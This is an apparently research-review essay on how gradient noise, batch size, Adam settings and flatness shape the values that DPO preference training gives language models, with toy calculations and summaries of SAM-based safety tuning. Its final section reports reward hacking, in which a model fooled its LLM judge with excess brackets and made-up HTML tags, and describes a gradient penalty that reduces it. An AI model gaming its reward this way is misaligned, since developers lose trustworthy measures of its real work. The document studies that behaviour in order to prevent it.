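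| 0.47 | 1.12, 0.89 | 2.05 | 830 | 26,600 |

The weights approach balance, and the sharpness approaches its minimum of 2. The larger batch needs 32 times as many steps and, because each step uses 32 labels, about 1,000 times as many labels. Bhandari and colleagues' single DPO pass at batch size 32 took only about 281 updates, so such a slow drift may not have time to matter in practice.

These step counts are slightly too high because updates toward the noisy targets keep the product uv fluctuating around 1, which adds to the residual. A formula in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) implies that r² averages (s²/B) × 2/(2 − ηh). With a learning rate of 0.05, this average is 12% above s²/B at the starting point and 5% above it at balance, so the first halving takes around 250 steps at batch size 1.

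Damian and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a wide class of models. Noise of strength s² makes the weights jitter across the valley with a variance of about λ/2 in each steep direction, where λ = ηs²/B. In a direction with curvature h, this jitter raises the average loss by ½ × h × λ/2, or λh/4. The rise is smaller where the valley is wider, so the weights tend to drift there. The result is an effective loss of

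L + λR, where R is about a quarter of the sum of the curvatures

At larger learning rates, R penalizes the steepest directions more than in proportion to their steepness. The theorem requires a smooth model, a learning rate below the stability limit, small λ and a start near a zero-loss solution. It guarantees only that SGD comes close to a point where the effective loss has no slope, which need not be the flattest solution overall. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) had already derived the penalty for square loss, but Damian and colleagues note that the movement proved there is too small to affect the model's predictions.

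One extension of the theorem covers the logistic loss, −log σ(z), which is also the DPO loss when z is the scaled margin. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped every time the algorithm draws it, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, and SGD drifts towards flatter solutions among those that give every example that margin. But raters' mistakes in a preference dataset stay the same from one pass to the next, and no real run brings every pair to the same margin.

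Damian and colleagues prepared two CIFAR-10 classifiers that fit the training images perfectly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. Plain SGD would have stayed at both solutions, because the gradient of every example was essentially zero. With 20% of labels randomly flipped, SGD left both solutions and reached flatter ones. The first classifier then matched the test accuracy of an ordinary SGD run, and the second came within 1 percentage point of it. These results don't show whether flatter solutions also behave better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

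### What the noise actually minimizes

The balancing in the two-weight model depends on a symmetry: doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) prove a "law of balance" for any loss with such a symmetry. In their one-dimensional case, the imbalance stays constant under infinitely small full-gradient steps and decays at a rate proportional to η/B under SGD. But when they replaced SGD noise with random noise of equal strength on each weight, the imbalance diverged. So the structure of SGD noise matters as well as its size, and adding random noise to the weights is not a substitute for using a small batch.

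Networks used for language often have this kind of symmetry. In a transformer's attention layers, it occurs between the matrices that compute queries and keys. LoRA has it too, because it adds a product of two smaller matrices to a frozen one. Ziyin and colleagues show that SGD equalizes the gradient noise in the two sets of weights, and *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) generalizes this to other symmetries. In larger models, SGD may equalize this noise without equalizing the sizes of the weights.

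The solution with the smallest gradient fluctuations can be quite different from the flattest one. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) exactly solves a model with many layers and several outputs, assuming that SGD picks the solution with the smallest fluctuations. If the label noise is equally strong in every output, that solution is also the flattest. If not, SGD may pick a sharper one. With two outputs, one of which has ten times the typical noise of the other, a very deep network ends up roughly ten times as sharp as the flattest solution.

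In supervised tests on several kinds of network, including transformers, Xu and colleagues found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched to full gradients, which points to gradient noise as the cause. I doubt raters are equally consistent about every quality they judge, so the label noise in DPO might well be uneven too. Adam adds a complication, because *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that Adam minimizes a different measure of sharpness than SGD does.

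### From gradient variance to values

So far, the two-weight model has shown no change in values. The solutions u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ give the same output for every input, so a drift from one to the other can't be detected from the model's outputs.

In slightly larger models, noise can affect what the network learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide network that can fit its data using the features it started with, while its weights hardly change. Label noise shrinks the first layer's weights until the network leaves this "lazy" regime and starts to learn features from the data. The number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/(η²s²), as in the two-weight model. The proof covers regression, and classification remains an open question. This is speculation, but if fine-tuning a language model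 resembles the lazy regime, noise might influence how much the model reuses its old features.

The modified loss suggests a more direct link to values. Its noise term penalizes tr(Σ), the variance of the gradients of individual preference pairs. This variance is high when the gradients point in different directions, as they would if the model learned a separate reason for each preference, such as that one answer mentions a refund and another starts with "Sure". It is lower when many gradients point in the same direction, as they would if one rule, such as honesty, explained all the preferences. More noise could therefore favour shared rules over pair-specific ones, and shared rules are more likely to carry over to new conversations.

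This is an inference from the theory of small models, and no theorem establishes it for language models. The step from low gradient variance to a shared rule is the most likely to fail, because small gradients can have low variance whether or not they point in the same direction.

A slightly larger version of the toy model shows how much depends on this step. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. The margin of each is the sum of a shared part, which counts for every pair, and a specific part that counts for that pair alone. Each part is a product of two weights, like uv, and the target margin is 1. One solution puts everything into the shared part, and another puts everything into the specific parts. Both fit perfectly, but on a new pair the first gives a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 0. With balanced weights, they compare as follows:

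| Quantity that noise might limit | Shared rule | Pair-specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures (drift from label noise) | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm of the Hessian (stability) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Gradient variance when every pair has the same small residual r | 0 | about 2r² |

The drift from label noise does not favor one solution over another. When label errors are independent, some pairs push their margins up and others push them down, so it makes no difference whether the pairs use the same weights. The stability limit works against the shared rule, because gradients that agree all add to the curvature in one direction. Only the gradient variance favors the shared rule, and only while all the pairs are still pushing the same way.

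DPO is closest to that last case. Its multiplier σ(−z) is always positive, so every pair keeps pushing its own margin up, however well the model already fits that pair. Contradictory labels weaken the resemblance because they reintroduce gradients that push in both directions.

Even then, noise has a smaller effect than the argument implies. The modified loss also contains (η/4)‖G‖², which is larger for the shared rule because its gradients add up. In this example, both solutions have the same total penalty at a batch size of 1. At a batch size of 32, the penalty on the pair-specific rules is about 3% of that on the shared rule. A smaller batch therefore helps the shared rule by removing a disadvantage it has at larger batch sizes.

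A much stronger effect, which doesn't depend on noise, also favors the shared rule. If all the weights start at the same size, the full gradient pushes the shared weights 1,000 times as hard as the weights for any one pair, because every pair contributes to the gradient on the shared weights. Ordinary training would therefore learn the shared rule first in this model at any batch size.

The argument is also limited for the choice between honesty and politeness, because both are shared rules. If noise favours whichever rule the pairs support most consistently, the result depends on the data. Suppose politeness distinguishes the preferred response in 95% of pairs and honesty in 70%. More noise would then, if anything, favour politeness, even if the raters cared most about honesty.

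## Does the theory hold for Adam and one short pass over the data?

The results on hidden penalties, stability and drift describe plain SGD, and the drift only becomes visible long after a model has fitted its data. Preference training usually uses AdamW, often with LoRA, for one to three passes over a few thousand pairs. The change of optimizer matters immediately, because Adam's average step from any given setting of the weights depends on the batch size, unlike plain SGD's.

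### Noise changes Adam's average step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and moves the weight by about η m/√v. Suppose the preferred answer is the more polite one in 95% of pairs and the more honest one in 70%. Suppose also that a separate weight controls each quality, and that each pair pushes that weight up by 1 if the preferred answer has more of the quality and down by 1 if it has less. The average push is then 0.9 for politeness and 0.4 for honesty.

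Plain SGD raises politeness 2.25 times as fast as honesty, whatever the batch size. Adam with the full gradient divides each push by its own size, so both qualities rise equally fast. In smaller batches, √v also contains the noise. For an average push μ with variance s² across pairs, the average step is roughly η μ/√(μ² + s²/B):

| Batch size | Politeness, step/η | Honesty, step/η | Honesty relative to politeness |
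|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| All pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More noise therefore makes this model favour politeness, the value its data support more consistently. As long as the pushes stay constant, training for longer doesn't change the ratio, so the shift would be systematic. But no language model stores honesty in a single weight, and the pushes change as the margins grow. The batch sizes in the table are also a poor guide to real models, where the noise in each weight's gradient is probably much larger and the shift would occur at larger batches.

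Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, prove a related result for linear classifiers with logistic loss. Training a linear reward model would be the same problem if the model could rank every training pair correctly. Earlier work showed that SGD converges to the same classifier for any batch size. Full-batch Adam converges to the classifier with the widest margin among those whose weights are all held to the same maximum size. On a family of specially constructed datasets, Adam with one example at a time converges to SGD's classifier instead. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, so it establishes that noise can change which classifier Adam reaches, but not that it does so in a short run.

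*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that carefully tuned SGD can compete with Adam on GPT-2-scale language models when batches are small, and links this to gradient noise.

### Adam's memory can make solutions sharper

*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) examines whether noise moves Adam towards flatter solutions. The answer depends on two Adam settings, β₁ and β₂, which are unrelated to the β in DPO. β₁ controls how slowly old gradients fade from m, and β₂ controls how slowly old squared gradients fade from v. At the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the average gradient in m is 9 steps old and the average squared gradient in v is 999 steps old.

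Their analysis first removes this memory. An old gradient belongs to old weights, so they replace it with the gradient at the current weights, plus a correction for how far the weights have moved since. Without noise, the correction is fairly simple. Each weight moves by about η per step, so a gradient from k steps ago differs from the current one by about

kη ∇‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is a measure of sharpness: multiplied by a small distance ρ, it is roughly the most the loss can rise if every weight may move by up to ρ. The old gradients in m add a push of strength 9 towards lower sharpness. Those in v sit in the denominator, so they add a push of strength 999 the other way. The total is −990, which means that noiseless Adam tends towards sharper regions.

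Next, Cattaneo and Shigida average the correction over all the orders in which a shuffled pass could present the data, as Smith and colleagues did for SGD. This leaves five noise terms, all proportional to 1/B. To interpret them, they replace each weight's own ratio of noise to signal with a single average, the simple noise scale, written 𝓑 here. Two of the terms then act on ‖g‖₁. Two others are small enough to neglect, and a heuristic argument suggests that the last has no consistent direction. The result is

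sharpness penalty = β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂) + C 𝓑/B

where C depends on β₁ and β₂. A positive penalty moves the weights towards flatter regions and a negative one towards sharper regions. With β₁ = 0.9, the formulas give:

| β₂ | Penalty | At B = 10𝓑 (little noise) | At B = 𝓑 (more noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 𝓑/B | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | −10 + 28 𝓑/B | −7 | 18 |
| 0.999 | −990 + 1,989 𝓑/B | −791 | 999 |

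Raising β₂ makes solutions sharper when batches are large and flatter when they are small. The effect reverses at a batch size of about 2𝓑, where 𝓑 is the noise scale. If DPO's noise scale were similar to the 128 to 256 examples measured for sentiment classification, a batch of 32 pairs would be well below that size. The formula is least reliable for such small batches because its derivation leaves out higher powers of the noise, and Cattaneo and Shigida trust it only for the direction of the effect.

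The experiments tested the reversal in ordinary language modelling, not in preference training. The first trained a 55-million-parameter Transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, for enough passes to overfit. At small batch sizes, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best performance on held-out text. This trend gradually reversed as the batch size increased.

The second experiment trained a 280-million-parameter Llama 3 model on 25 billion tokens of text without repeating any, using batches of either 64 sequences (96,000 updates) or 1,024 sequences (6,000 updates). Here too, the effect of β₂ on loss and sharpness reversed between the two batch sizes. Within each batch size, every run had the same number of updates, so the amount of training can't explain the trend. But the runs ended at different losses, so this was not a matched-loss comparison.

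With Adam, more noise raises the penalty in every row of the table, but the penalty can still be negative when there is little noise. Adding some noise then only weakens the tendency towards sharper solutions, rather than favouring flatter ones. The same change in 𝓑/B also has about 70 times as large an effect at β₂ = 0.999 as at β₂ = 0.95.

The measure of sharpness also matters. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* studies much longer runs with label noise, in which SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures for the individual weights, while Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of those curvatures. When the task was to learn a matrix as a product of two matrices, which resembles LoRA, Adam ended with a larger sum of curvatures and a higher test error than SGD, despite a similar training error. On a different problem, where only a few inputs mattered, lowering the sum of square roots helped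 Adam find those inputs with less data.

### Which Adam runs are equally noisy?

Matching η/√B is not quite enough to make two Adam runs equally noisy. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derive a full rule for multiplying the batch size by κ over the same number of passes:

- multiply the learning rate by √κ
- multiply 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ
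- divide ε, a small constant that Adam adds to √v, by √κ

The second part keeps the running averages covering the same number of examples as before. For example, increasing the batch size from 32 pairs to 128 doubles the learning rate and lowers β₁ from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996.

The derivation approximates Adam by a continuous random process. If the learning rate is η, each step covers η² units of time in this process, compared with η for SGD. Two runs that follow the rule approximate the same process. Malladi and colleagues prove that the average of any well-behaved smooth function of the weights is then nearly equal for the two runs, provided the learning rate is small enough. A model's probability of choosing the honest answer could be such a function. If two matched runs still learned different values on average, either the approximation failed or something other than the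 noise level caused the difference.

In image classification on CIFAR-10, test accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192. In larger experiments, the gaps were at most 1.5 points in image accuracy and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Malladi and colleagues also increased the noise directly. They used a weighted sum of two batch gradients, with one positive and one negative weight that add up to 1, which leaves the average gradient unchanged but amplifies the noise. After they adjusted the other settings to match, an image classifier followed nearly the same course as in ordinary training.

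The square-root rule requires noise to be much larger than signal. In Li, Wang and colleagues' mathematics training, the learning curves separated once batches became very large, as expected if that condition failed. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a range of scaling rules and finds that the square-root rule fits only one of the two regimes it examines. It is also unclear how well the simple noise scale predicts the batch size at which the condition fails. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out that the usual justification for the noise scale assumes SGD, so the noise scale may not predict the largest efficient batch size for Adam.

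If two runs with different batch sizes had the same η/√B, β₁ and β₂, Adam's running averages would cover different amounts of data in each. According to Cattaneo and Shigida's analysis, this difference alone can affect sharpness.

### When every example is new

The strongest evidence that noise hardly matters comes from experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023). They tested whether noisy runs follow a "golden path", the path training would take without noise, when no example is repeated. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam on web text, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 partway through. They then compared its loss curve and, at the same loss, its predictions with those of a model trained at 512 from the start.

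The measure was total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Averaged over 32,000 text samples, the distance between these models was almost the same as between two low-noise models with different seeds. A model that stayed at batch size 64 remained farther away. Vyas and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier that switched from batch size 32 to 512.

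After the noise was reduced, its earlier effects on average predictions were therefore no larger than the usual variation between random seeds. Decaying the learning rate to zero also reduces noise towards the end of a run. On this view, a preference-training run with such a schedule should lose most of the effects of its earlier noise.

These results are in some tension with Smith and colleagues' theory, which predicts a hidden penalty even in a single pass. The penalty could exist but be too weak to notice in these experiments. Liu, Xie and colleagues had already given a different reason to expect an effect with fresh data in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). Language-model gradients stay noisy even when the loss is as low as possible, because several words can follow the same text. They prove that this noise moves SGD towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest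 possible loss.

Liu and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss performed differently on later tasks, and the flatter ones did better. Performance on those tasks kept improving after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. However, they varied training time, model size and training algorithm while keeping the batch size at 4,096, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of noise. They also trained for more than 30,000 steps. Contradictory labels similarly keep DPO's gradient noise from vanishing, but a short run is unlikely to reach the stage the theorem describes.

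Later work leaves the golden path hypothesis plausible but unproved. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports different results in its language-model and image experiments, consistent with the distinction between fresh and repeated data. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), noisy and noiseless training learn the same features in the same order, but the paper lists the conditions under which the hypothesis holds as an open question.

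The theory's main condition is that training doesn't repeat examples, so only the first pass over a small preference dataset meets it. Even that pass may repeat a lot of material if the dataset contains several pairs for each prompt. Starting from a pretrained model could make training more likely to follow the golden path, because small changes to the weights may keep the loss close to quadratic. Vyas and colleagues proved that SGD noise leaves the average path unchanged when the loss is quadratic. But their proof doesn't cover Adam, where noise changes the average step even if the gradient is constant.

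The DPO run is also much shorter, at 281 updates in total. In the GPT-2 experiment on loss curves, the switch to larger batches came after 2,880 updates, about ten times as many. It isn't clear that a noisy preference run would have time to return to the path.

### Is there enough time for drift?

In the two-weight model, the imbalance halves every 8,900 steps at batch size 32, so it would shrink by only 2% in the 281 steps of one pass over the 9,000 examples. One pass at batch size 8 would shrink it by 30%, and one pass at batch size 1 would halve it about 32 times. Smaller batches shrink the imbalance more per pass because they add noise to each step and allow more steps.

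The same slowness occurs in models with more than two weights. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* distinguishes two phases of training for both SGD and Adam. With learning rate η, reaching the valley floor takes roughly on the order of 1/η steps, and moving along it takes on the order of 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the length of the first phase and quadruples the length of the second. If a preference run ends during the first phase, we can learn little about it from theorems about the second.

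The noise level may matter less if training runs long enough. In the same paper's analysis of label noise, the condition for where Adam can settle does not depend on the strength of the noise, provided ε is zero. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained a small two-layer network with label-noise SGD at nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. All nine approached the same predicted solution, and less noise mainly reduced the fluctuations around it. Because a noisier run drifts faster, a difference between noise levels could therefore appear partway through training and disappear later.

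Short runs also weaken the effect of Adam's memory. With β₂ = 0.999, the average age of the squared gradients in v would be about 133 steps after 281 updates, compared with 999 steps in a long run. Cattaneo and Shigida's formula for finite runs then gives a noiseless sharpness penalty of about −124 instead of −990.

Noise could still affect a large model within 281 updates. The toy model's halving time depends on its learning rate and label noise, and neither translates directly into the settings of a DPO run. A language model's weights can also move in a great many directions, and each weight affects every token of a response. Even a complete drift changes nothing in the toy model, but a small drift in a sensitive direction could change a language model's answers.

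Noise can also have effects without a valley floor. At Adam's first update, v contains only the current batch's squared gradient, so each weight moves by about η in the direction that batch pushes it. In the honesty and politeness example, noise at batch size 1 therefore favours politeness from the first step.

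## Do flatter solutions behave better outside the training data?

Even if noise moves preference training towards flatter solutions, those solutions may not generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats the two claims as separate hypotheses, and suggests that flat solutions may generalize poorly when data are scarce. Preference datasets are often small, so this may apply to preference training.

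The usual argument for flatness is that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum. The argument is less convincing for the business-plan test, where the shift is large because politeness counts against the honest answer instead of for it.

### How to measure sharpness

Researchers measure sharpness by moving the weights slightly and recording how much the training loss rises. Worst-case sharpness uses the direction that raises the loss most. At a minimum of the loss, moving a distance ρ in that direction raises it by about ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. Average-case sharpness uses random directions. If each weight moves by a random amount with standard deviation ρ, the loss rises on average by about ρ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures.

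Both measures can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In the two-weight model, the solutions u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 are equivalent, but the first has a sharpness of 2 and the second about 100. In many real networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can also change the sharpness without changing the behaviour. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) traces this objection to a 2017 paper and notes that it undermines the standard measures based on the Hessian.

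Adaptive sharpness avoids this objection by moving each weight in proportion to its size. The average-case version multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of that weight, then adds the results. At u = v = 1, both curvatures are 1, so the total is 2. At u = 10, v = 0.1, the curvatures are 0.01 and 100 and the squared weights are 100 and 0.01, so each product is 1 and the total is again 2.

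In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out that adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a model is. In DPO, the curvature of a pair's loss with respect to its margin z is σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.018 at z = 4. By this measure, a run could look 14 times as flat just because it trained for longer and its margins grew.

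Attention layers and LoRA pose a further problem because their symmetries go beyond rescaling. For example, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix without changing the model's output. Scaling each weight separately doesn't correct for all such changes. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that existing flatness measures fail for transformers because of these symmetries, and propose one that accounts for them.

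Other papers change the measure in different ways. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature using the Fisher information matrix, so the size of a change in the weights depends on how much it affects the model's output probabilities. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) uses a "soft rank" of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably. This measure gave good estimates of the gap between training and test loss, except for overconfident models. The test examples are similar in kind to the training data, so a measure that predicts this gap may not predict what a model does when values conflict.

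Even a perfect measure might have nothing to say about honesty and politeness. Suppose the rewards for honesty (h) and politeness (p) are each a product of two weights of equal size, and the training loss is ½(h + p − 4)². The three rules from the earlier example then compare as follows:

| Rule learned | h | p | Sum of curvatures | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 4 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
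| Politeness only | 0 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The plain sum is the same for all three rules. The adaptive version favours the mixed rule, which picks the honest answer half the time, but does not distinguish honesty from politeness. In a real model, any difference in flatness between honesty and politeness would have to come from how the model represents them and the data present them.

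### Flat and sharp models on unfamiliar inputs

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether flatness predicts behaviour out of distribution. All their models came from supervised training. One set was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Almost all of these were fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings. Adaptive sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on new photographs of the same kind. The flatter versions consistently made more errors on sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs.

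The learning rate is a likely explanation. Higher learning rates were associated with flatter solutions, but they also moved the models further from CLIP's original features, which worked better on unfamiliar images. Preference training also starts from a pretrained model, so a high learning rate could produce a flatter solution and separately damage what the model learned in pretraining.

A second set of models, closer to the question about values, contained 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and performed almost equally well on familiar examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs for which a shortcut based on shared words gives the wrong answer. On one part of this test, error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, so the copies had learned very different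 rules from the same data. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative.

Flatter networks had lower test error in some narrower comparisons, such as among small convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation. This pattern did not hold across different kinds of augmentation, and it was absent in vision transformers.

Later work has not settled the question. Da Silva and colleagues report a strong correlation between their measure and generalization for transformers on image and text classification, so poor measurement may explain some of the weak results from 2023. But Mason-Williams and colleagues, who also used measures that resist rescaling, found that image classifiers trained with weight decay, data augmentation or a method designed to find flat solutions often ended up sharper. These sharper models tended to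 be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. They attribute the sharpness to more detailed decision boundaries, which they say need more precise weights.

Theory doesn't guarantee a benefit from flatness either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2026) finds that flatness alone does not ensure good performance on new data in convex problems, where the loss has a single valley. A solution can also be flat for the total loss and still sharp for individual domains, as Song, Hwang and colleagues show in *DGSAM* (2025). For example, if 5% of preference pairs involve a conflict between honesty and politeness and have a curvature of 20, while the rest have a curvature of 1, the average curvature is only about 2.

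### Training for flatness with preference pairs

Correlations like these cannot show what happens when a developer flattens a solution on purpose. The standard method for doing so is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, in two steps. SAM first computes the gradient g and moves the weights uphill by ρg/‖g‖. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. For small ρ, the second gradient is approximately

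g + ρHg/‖g‖

where H is the Hessian. This is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, so SAM penalizes long gradients. The hidden penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD is similar, but with SAM a developer sets the strength directly.

SAM may improve generalization for reasons other than flatness. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that SAM helps out of distribution by suppressing features the model has already learned well, which lets it learn other features better. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a small theoretical model of attention, in which SAM had a weaker bias towards simple features. If honesty is harder to learn than politeness, SAM might therefore help a model learn honesty better for reasons unrelated to flatness.

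In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a version of SAM to address a known problem in DPO, where preferred responses can become less likely during training. They trace the problem to the part of the loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

For example, a model might assign a probability of 80% to its most likely response, 15% to the preferred response and 5% to the rejected response. A step that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response reduces its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's current probability. For a step of size 1, the logits change by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95, and the new probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. The preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one, and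 the most likely response gains what both lose.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. If both responses were single words following the same prompt, the two pushes on the model's most likely word would cancel exactly, and the preferred response would become more likely. But real responses contain many words, each with different text before it, so the cancellation is incomplete.

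To see how SAM could help, Luo and colleagues split the model's error, the difference between its probabilities and the target, into parts along directions of different curvature λ. One step multiplies each part by about

1 − ημ(λ + rλ²)

where η is the learning rate, μ is the squared length of the input features and r is proportional to SAM's distance ρ. For a preferred response, the error shrinks, fastest where the curvature is high. In this analysis, training against a rejected response amounts to using a negative η, so its error grows, again fastest where the curvature is high. With ημ = −0.1 and λ = 0.5, the factor is 1.05 without SAM. Setting r to 1 raises it to 1.075, which makes the problem worse, while setting r to −1 lowers it to 1.025.

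The perturbation must therefore have the same sign as the learning rate. Ordinary DPO code already meets this condition when ρ is positive, because it keeps the learning rate positive and reverses the sign of the rejected response's term in the loss, which also reverses which direction is uphill.

SAM nearly doubles the cost of each update, so Luo and colleagues perturbed only the output layer, a variant called logits-SAM. It added 2–3% to the training time. With the best ρ they tried for each dataset, it improved DPO as follows:

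| Model and test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue: wins against preferred responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: wins against preferred responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard: wins | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench: score out of 10 | 5.49 | 5.79 |

For Mistral, the sum of the curvatures fell by 11%. Training loss stayed close to that of ordinary DPO while loss on held-out pairs improved, so this is roughly a matched-loss comparison. The gains depended on ρ. Of the four nonzero values tested on summaries, only one did better than ordinary DPO in comparisons with the preferred responses.

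These benchmarks measure response quality, not which value prevails when two conflict. A test of harmful requests is slightly more relevant. A small Gemma model refused 72.3% of the requests before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. All the published rates on this test are multiples of 1/65, so there may have been only 65 requests. In that case, logits-SAM led to three more refusals than DPO alone.

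### Flattening only the weights linked to safety

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, tested flattening on unfamiliar safety benchmarks. Their method, ShaPO, applies SAM only to neurons that seem to matter for safety. To find these neurons, they trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal activations, then selected the 1% of neurons whose output directions best matched the classifier's. They perturbed these neurons once every five updates.

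The clearest test of flattening used ordinary DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Yang and colleagues trained it on safety preferences and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, both on held-out data from the same dataset and on four other benchmarks:

| Weights perturbed | Same dataset | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 28.6% |
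| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Safety-related neurons | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Flattening the safety-related neurons reduced successful attacks on the other benchmarks by 2.5 percentage points but didn't reduce them on the original dataset. When scored by a second automatic judge, the attack success rate on the other benchmarks fell by a similar amount, from 16.9% to 14.1%. This is the best evidence from preference training that flatness can matter specifically out of distribution. However, the effect is small, and without results from several random seeds, it's hard to know how much of it is chance.

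The headline results show a much larger improvement, but most of it doesn't come from flattening. Averaged over the four other benchmarks and both judges, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 22.9% with DPO to 0.7% with a version of ShaPO that also used an external reward model. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand unreliable labels, reached 2.1% without flattening, and the reward model helped as well. When Yang and colleagues added the same reward model to Dr.DPO, 2.3% of attacks succeeded according to the first judge, compared with 1.3% for the full method.

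The largest curvature of the loss fell from 15.0 with DPO to 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO, while safety improved. But ShaPO also produced the largest margins between preferred and rejected responses, and large margins alone lower the curvature of this loss. The lower curvature may therefore partly reflect stronger training.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the training labels. ShaPO kept a higher win rate than the other methods at every level of corruption. The version with the reward model did best, which is unsurprising because that model had not learned from the reversed labels.

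All these tests measure one value, harmlessness, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score for resisting attacks. The tests show that flattening can help harmlessness generalize to new kinds of requests, but not whether the model would put harmlessness ahead of a competing value.

### Flatness and reward hacking

Reward hacking comes closer to a choice between values. It occurs when a model earns a high reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing what the developer wanted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that such mistakes often create sharp peaks in the reward. For example, a strange piece of formatting might fool the scorer, while a slightly different response would not. They penalized the squared length of the gradient during reinforcement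 learning to keep the model away from these peaks.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a conventional KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In similar runs without a penalty, a model added excess brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge.

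They also tracked a 1-billion-parameter model as it learned to write summaries. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the solution became flatter and the reward model judged the responses more accurately, all at about the same time. This supports the idea that flat regions contain fewer exploitable mistakes, at least for this model and task.

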